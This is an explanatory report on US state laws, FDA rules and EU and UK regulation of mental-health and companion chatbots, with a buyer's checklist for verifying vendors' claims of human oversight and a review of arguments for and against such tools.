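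Three of the main laws deal with mental-health care: the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) and the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025). Two others cover companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with the user: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and New York's Article 47, which begins with the definitions in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. California also has a law, AB 489, against AI that poses as a licensed health professional, as Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains.

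All of these laws were in force in December 2026.

| State | Who must comply | What a licensed person must review | Crisis plan | Banned claims | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy to the public; licensed therapists who use AI | Therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans that AI drafts; AI analyses of client progress | None | Advertising therapy that no licensed professional conducts | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation |
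| Nevada | Anyone who provides an AI system; mental-health clinicians; public schools | AI output used for billing or for files and notes on individual sessions | None | That an AI is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or can provide professional care | State health division; up to $15,000 per violation; licensing boards discipline clinicians |
| Utah | Suppliers of generative chatbots that people would expect to treat or help manage a mental-health condition | Nothing, unless the supplier wants a legal defence | Only as part of that defence | None listed, but the chatbot must disclose that it is AI | Consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation |
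| California | Operators of companion chatbots; for AB 489, anyone who develops or deploys AI | Nothing | A published protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to crisis services | That a licensed health professional provides the AI's output | Under SB 243, injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York | Operators of companion chatbots | Nothing | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with a crisis referral | None listed, but the operator must tell users they are not talking to a human | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |

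### Where supervision does not make a chatbot lawful

A chatbot can be illegal even if a therapist supervises it closely. In Illinois, a therapist may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", which the law defines to include reassurance, guidance and emotional support in a professional setting. A therapist who assigned clients a chatbot coach to use between sessions would probably break the law, even if the therapist read every message. The law lets therapists approve treatment plans that AI has drafted, but it has no similar exception for conversations.

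Nevada's law has much the same effect. Clinicians there may use AI for scheduling, billing, records and notes, but not in providing care directly to patients. Public schools may not use it to do the mental-health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, which matters to autistic pupils who get support at school.

Both states make an exception for self-help products that don't claim to offer therapy. Someone in Chicago who confides in ChatGPT on their own is probably unaffected, but someone whose therapist wants to supervise their use of a purpose-built tool may not be able to use it. The laws stop companies from selling unlicensed "therapy", but they also push people away from one of the better-supervised ways to use these tools.

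Illinois also forbids therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, the ban could cover software that alerts a therapist to a client's suicidal thoughts. The state may well interpret it more narrowly, but a service should get legal advice before relying on such alerts. The act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so psychiatrists need legal advice too.

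A social coach such as Noora is hard to classify under state law. Illinois defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's behavioural health, which could cover practice at empathetic replies. Nevada's definition concerns mental illnesses and emotional or behavioural disorders, so a tool that teaches conversation without claiming to treat autism has a stronger case for falling outside it.

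### Optional oversight in Utah

Utah allows mental-health chatbots and regulates how suppliers run them. A chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers may not sell users' messages or use them to choose advertisements. Scripted tools such as PTSDialogue are exempt.

Utah's law also describes human oversight in more detail than the other four laws do, but leaves it optional. If the state accuses a supplier of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing rules, the supplier can defend itself by showing that it filed a written safety policy and followed it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, how users can report harm, and how the supplier responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. It must also provide for regular, objective safety reviews, which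 the supplier's own staff may carry out.

The policy must describe tests to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Even the Therabot trial couldn't have shown this, because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list. The defence also doesn't protect a supplier that sells users' data or fails to disclose that its chatbot is AI.

The definition in Utah's law covers AI that writes unscripted text "with limited or no human oversight", but the law doesn't define "limited". A supplier whose staff approve every message could argue that the law doesn't apply to it.

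### Crisis rules in California and New York

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A warm therapy chatbot that remembers its users could easily qualify. Noora probably wouldn't, because its users can't chat freely with it.

From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This number will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users were in danger, that detection had improved, or that the system was raising more false alarms. Operators don't have to report whether anyone followed up on those referrals.

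New York uses a narrower definition, which covers only AI companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A developer might avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions. For covered products, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) calls for a notice that directs the user to crisis services. Software can provide this notice by itself, so a developer can comply without employing a clinician. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that users can't sue under the law.

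California went further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119. Operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The law also limits how long minors can use chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) adds that the law requires independent child-safety audits and lets harmed children sue, or their parents sue on their behalf.

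The parental alert is a real escalation duty because someone who knows the child has to hear about the danger. It could help the many young people who tell nobody that they use chatbots for support. But a teenager who fears a parent's reaction may stop mentioning self-harm, so operators should explain the alert before the first conversation.

California's governor also signed AB 1979 that month. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), clinics may not let AI perform on its own any clinical function that legally requires a licence. Companies that offer health chatbots for diagnosing, treating or managing a condition will also have to follow the state's medical-privacy law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026).

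California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 903, on 30 September that would have prohibited AI from providing or advertising therapy (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The state therefore bans chatbots from posing as licensed therapists but does not ban therapy chatbots themselves.

Lists of states that ban AI therapy chatbots can disagree, so a service should read the statute in every state where it has users. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, names Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. But Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app company, describes Tennessee's law as a rule about advertising only. The survey doesn't list Colorado or Maine, perhaps because it left out laws that Moen couldn't read on an official site.

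### When a chatbot is a medical device

Under US federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can judge that intention from the product's label, instructions and advertising. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a condition is exempt. FDA also has a policy of not enforcing device rules against low-risk products that make only general wellness claims.

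A chatbot's legal status can therefore depend on how its maker describes it. These examples are invented, and FDA would consider the whole product as well as the sentence.

| Claim | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Helps you unwind after work" | General wellness |
| "Helps autistic adults practise small talk" | Probably not a device, because it teaches a skill without claiming to treat a condition |
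| "Helps doctors diagnose autism" | Medical device |
| "Reduces PTSD symptoms" | Medical device |
| "Helps veterans overcome trauma. For wellness only." | Probably a device, despite the second sentence |

A maker that labels its chatbot a wellness product doesn't have to show FDA that the chatbot is safe and effective. But users of a chatbot sold for stress will sometimes describe an assault or a plan to kill themselves, so that chatbot needs the same crisis plan as one sold for PTSD.

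FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. FDA had not authorised any by then. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot that a clinician prescribes to an adult with depression, and then versions that people could get without a prescription or that made the diagnosis in place of a clinician. Each change removes a chance for a clinician to notice that the chatbot is unsuitable.

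Committee members wanted human involvement, a way to reach a person in an emergency, and continued monitoring after release. They were more concerned about use without a clinician. Their advice does not bind the FDA. The agency revised its general wellness guidance in January 2026, but neither the guidance nor the meeting set a minimum number of reviewers, a response time or a share of conversations that people must read.

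Nicholas Jacobson, who co-developed Therabot, suggests in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that regulators set the level of human oversight according to a tool's intended use, its risk and how safely it has worked on its own. They could then enforce that level through audits and mandatory reports. This would be more useful than a general demand for "a human in the loop", because a company would know what evidence would let it reduce supervision.

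In the European Union, software intended to treat a condition also counts as a medical device, and an outside body must assess most such software before it is sold. Under the EU's AI Act, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to AI. The act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but this requirement does not apply yet.

In the UK, the medicines and devices regulator considers both a product's purpose and how it works. NHS safety standards also require the supplier and the NHS organisation using the product to each name a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. This gives a buyer a specific person to question about the product's risks.

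### Recommending a chatbot to a patient

A clinician who recommends a chatbot has professional duties beyond these laws. Under the American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI in practice, psychologists should obtain informed consent, check a tool's accuracy and privacy, and keep responsibility for clinical decisions. In a health advisory that November, the association warned against using chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional. The American Psychiatric Association's model for evaluating apps starts with who made the app and what happens to the data, then covers evidence, ease of use and how well the app fits into treatment.

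In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a paper for an American Medical Informatics Association summit, Grando and Solomonides (2026) use a fictional patient, Nico, to show how recommending a chatbot can go wrong. Nico leaves hospital after treatment for anxiety and substance misuse. No outpatient care is available, so his care team suggests a chatbot without telling him that it isn't a licensed clinician and can't manage a crisis.

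Nico gradually tells the chatbot things he no longer tells his family or therapist. It answers his hopelessness with generic encouragement, misses his growing suicidal thoughts and alerts nobody. When his family raises concerns, the care team can't see what he wrote or how the chatbot replied.

The care team could have prevented much of this before Nico went home. He had no regular clinician, and they recommended a tool with no escalation route. That combination is the most likely to leave a crisis unnoticed. Clear warnings would have helped, but Nico also needed someone to check on him.

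A clinician recommending a chatbot for PTSD should first test it with messages like the patient's, including one that asks for permission to avoid something. The clinician and patient can then agree on a narrow use for it, such as practising a worksheet but not describing the trauma. They should also decide who will read the conversations and what the patient will do in a crisis at night. At each later appointment, the clinician should ask what the chatbot advised and whether the patient has started avoiding more places.

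A clinician should first ask an autistic patient what they want help with. Later, the clinician can ask whether the chatbot's advice is making social life easier or just making the patient work harder to appear typical. In either case, the clinician should record the recommendation so that a colleague who takes over knows about the chatbot.

None of this makes the recommendation lawful in Illinois or Nevada, so the clinician needs to check that first.

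### How to check a claim of human oversight

Companies use "human oversight" to describe very different arrangements. "Developed with clinicians" may mean that clinicians advised on the design but stopped being involved before launch. "Clinically reviewed" may mean that clinicians reviewed only a set of exercises, while a model writes everything else. A buyer can find out more by asking six questions and requesting evidence for each answer.

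| Question | Useful evidence | Answer that settles little |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews conversations? | Number of reviewers, their jobs and their monthly hours | "Our clinical team" |
| What are their qualifications? | Licences, and experience with PTSD or autism | "Mental-health experts" |
| Which conversations do they read? | Last month's total, the number flagged, and the numbers read from flagged and random samples | "We monitor conversations" |
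| How soon do they read them? | Typical and slowest times, with nights shown separately | "24/7 monitoring" |
| What can they do? | Records of reviewers pausing the chatbot, correcting advice or contacting a user | "They can escalate concerns" |
| What has changed as a result? | A dated fault, its repair, and test results from before and after | "We are always improving" |

For an autism tool, the second question should also cover autistic reviewers. A licensed psychologist may be qualified to judge a crisis but still miss why some social advice is patronising.

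Simple arithmetic can disprove some claims. Suppose a company with 20,000 conversations a month says that its six clinicians review every one. At five minutes each, this would take 1,667 hours. If each clinician can read for 120 hours a month, the team has 720 hours, enough for 43% of the conversations. Either the clinicians are skimming, or software does most of the reading and the company calls that review.

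Response times can also mislead. Suppose staff answer 80 daytime alerts in five minutes each and 20 night-time alerts in eight hours each. The median response time is five minutes, even though the average is 100 minutes and anyone in danger at night waits eight hours.

The buyer can then compare the answers with documents the company is required to produce. A company covered by SB 243 must publish details of its crisis protocol. A company relying on Utah's legal defence must have filed a safety policy, and a buyer can ask for a copy. If a company says FDA has cleared its product, the buyer should look up the product in FDA's database and read the use it was cleared for. Clearance for adults with depression doesn't support a claim about PTSD, and registering with FDA isn't clearance.

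A practical test is better still. The buyer can ask for test accounts and agree with the company that test conversations will take place during the month, without saying when. This agreement matters because a fake emergency could take staff away from a real one. One conversation should involve an obvious crisis at night. Another should contain no crisis words, such as one in which a user with PTSD keeps asking the chatbot to approve staying at home. At the end of the month, the company shows when its software and staff detected each test and what they did.

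Buyers should repeat the check when the company changes the model. They should also ask to see a completed incident record. A company with many users and no recorded incidents may be failing to detect incidents.

Individual users can't demand staffing figures, but before they start using a product they can check whether a person can read their messages, at what hours, and whether anyone would contact them in a crisis. If the product doesn't make this clear, it is safest to assume that nobody is monitoring their messages.

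### The check applied to three tools

Noora and Socrates 2.0 are research tools, while Ash is already on the market. The table uses their developers' published accounts.

| Question | Noora | Socrates 2.0 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews, with what qualification? | Two raters | CBT therapists, according to the protocol | Clinicians |
| Which conversations? | 300 of 3,988 user replies from the trial | Study transcripts | A random 600, plus some that software flagged |
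| How soon? | Not stated | Not stated, but not live | After the conversation |
| Power to act? | Researchers corrected a fault that showed some users the wrong statements | No live intervention; users had to seek help elsewhere | Software shows a crisis banner; clinicians confirm missed risks |
| What changed? | Researchers replaced the ten affected participants | No findings published from the planned review | The company changed how many flags trigger a clinician's review |

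Ash has the best evidence of ongoing human review, including numbers that outsiders can examine. The published audit covers only suicide and self-harm, so a therapist considering Ash for a patient with PTSD should ask Slingshot AI whether reviewers also look for replies that encourage avoidance. The therapist should also ask how soon a clinician can contact a user in danger.

The evidence for Socrates 2.0 would not support a claim of live human supervision, and its developers didn't make one. The main piece of missing information is the result of the planned transcript review.

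Before offering Noora, a school or clinic should settle who will respond if a user types about their own distress, and who will check the live grading outside the trial. Noora's published accounts don't cover either point. Grow Therapy has published a fuller description of its process than any of these three, but it leaves out the staffing and error figures a buyer would need.

### Should people use these tools at all?

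PTSD Resolution's *The Chatbot Doesn't Know You* (2026) argues that only humans should provide therapy. The UK charity treats veterans, reservists and their families through about 200 therapists. Its main objections are that chatbots tend to soothe people who need to be questioned, can't see a face or hear a pause, and have no professional duty of care. The first objection is especially strong for PTSD, since a patient may need a therapist to challenge avoidance that feels comforting.

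The charity also offers free treatment as an alternative. Clients wait 12 days on average for a first session, and a course of treatment costs the charity about £910. It reports that 82% complete treatment and 66% recover fully from PTSD, citing a 2025 study in *Occupational Medicine*. These figures are encouraging, but the charity gives no comparison group, so they don't show how its clients would have done with another treatment. Anyone who can see a suitable therapist within 12 days has little reason to rely on a chatbot, but most people with PTSD are not eligible for this charity's help, and many wait much longer.

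Professional groups have made a similar case for legal limits. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social workers' association (NASW-NV), supports AB 406 as a defence against unaccountable products that claim to offer therapy. The association mentions both public safety and the integrity of licensed professionals. Its members would lose work to successful chatbots, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

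Others would allow chatbots under a clinician's supervision. Jacobson takes this view for now, and thinks no generative AI can safely treat diagnosed mental-health conditions on its own. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman goes further in the same American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, arguing that AI should support human judgement and never operate independently of it. The legal scholar Hank Greely would require a human unless AI's promoters could show that care was at least as good without one.

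The psychologist Robert Levenson warns that terrible failures by chatbots will attract attention, but policymakers also need to know how often human therapists fail in similar cases. Human supervisors get tired and lose concentration, so researchers should test supervision as a component of treatment, for example by giving patients the same chatbot and randomly assigning them different amounts of clinician review.

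England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence says that services can consider computerised trauma-focused CBT for some adults with PTSD who prefer it to seeing a therapist in person, provided that a trained practitioner supports them. These programmes follow set content, so the recommendation doesn't extend to a chatbot that writes its own replies.

The third position focuses on people who have no clinician. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that AB 406 could deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". The shortage of clinicians is real. Even the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, which promoted the vetoed California ban, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental-health providers.

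A shortage of therapists doesn't make a chatbot safe or effective. People without a clinician often have the strongest claim to access, but they would also be the least protected, because they have nobody to notice when the chatbot gives bad advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) raised this concern about people who come to depend on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight.

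The access argument is strongest for narrow tools that can do little harm, such as a coach for planning a day or practising a conversation, and weakest for an unsupervised chatbot that prompts people to relive a trauma. For tools between these extremes, a service can employ clinicians for users who have none of their own, as in Sona's study. This costs more than software alone, and some users will object to being contacted, but it gives people access without leaving them to judge every reply by themselves.

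Banning specialised chatbots also won't stop people from asking general-purpose ones for help. A state that bans AI therapy should check whether residents move to supervised care or to ChatGPT. Nevada already has to publish advice on crisis services and on using AI for mental-health problems, so it could begin by asking people who read that advice where they then sought help.
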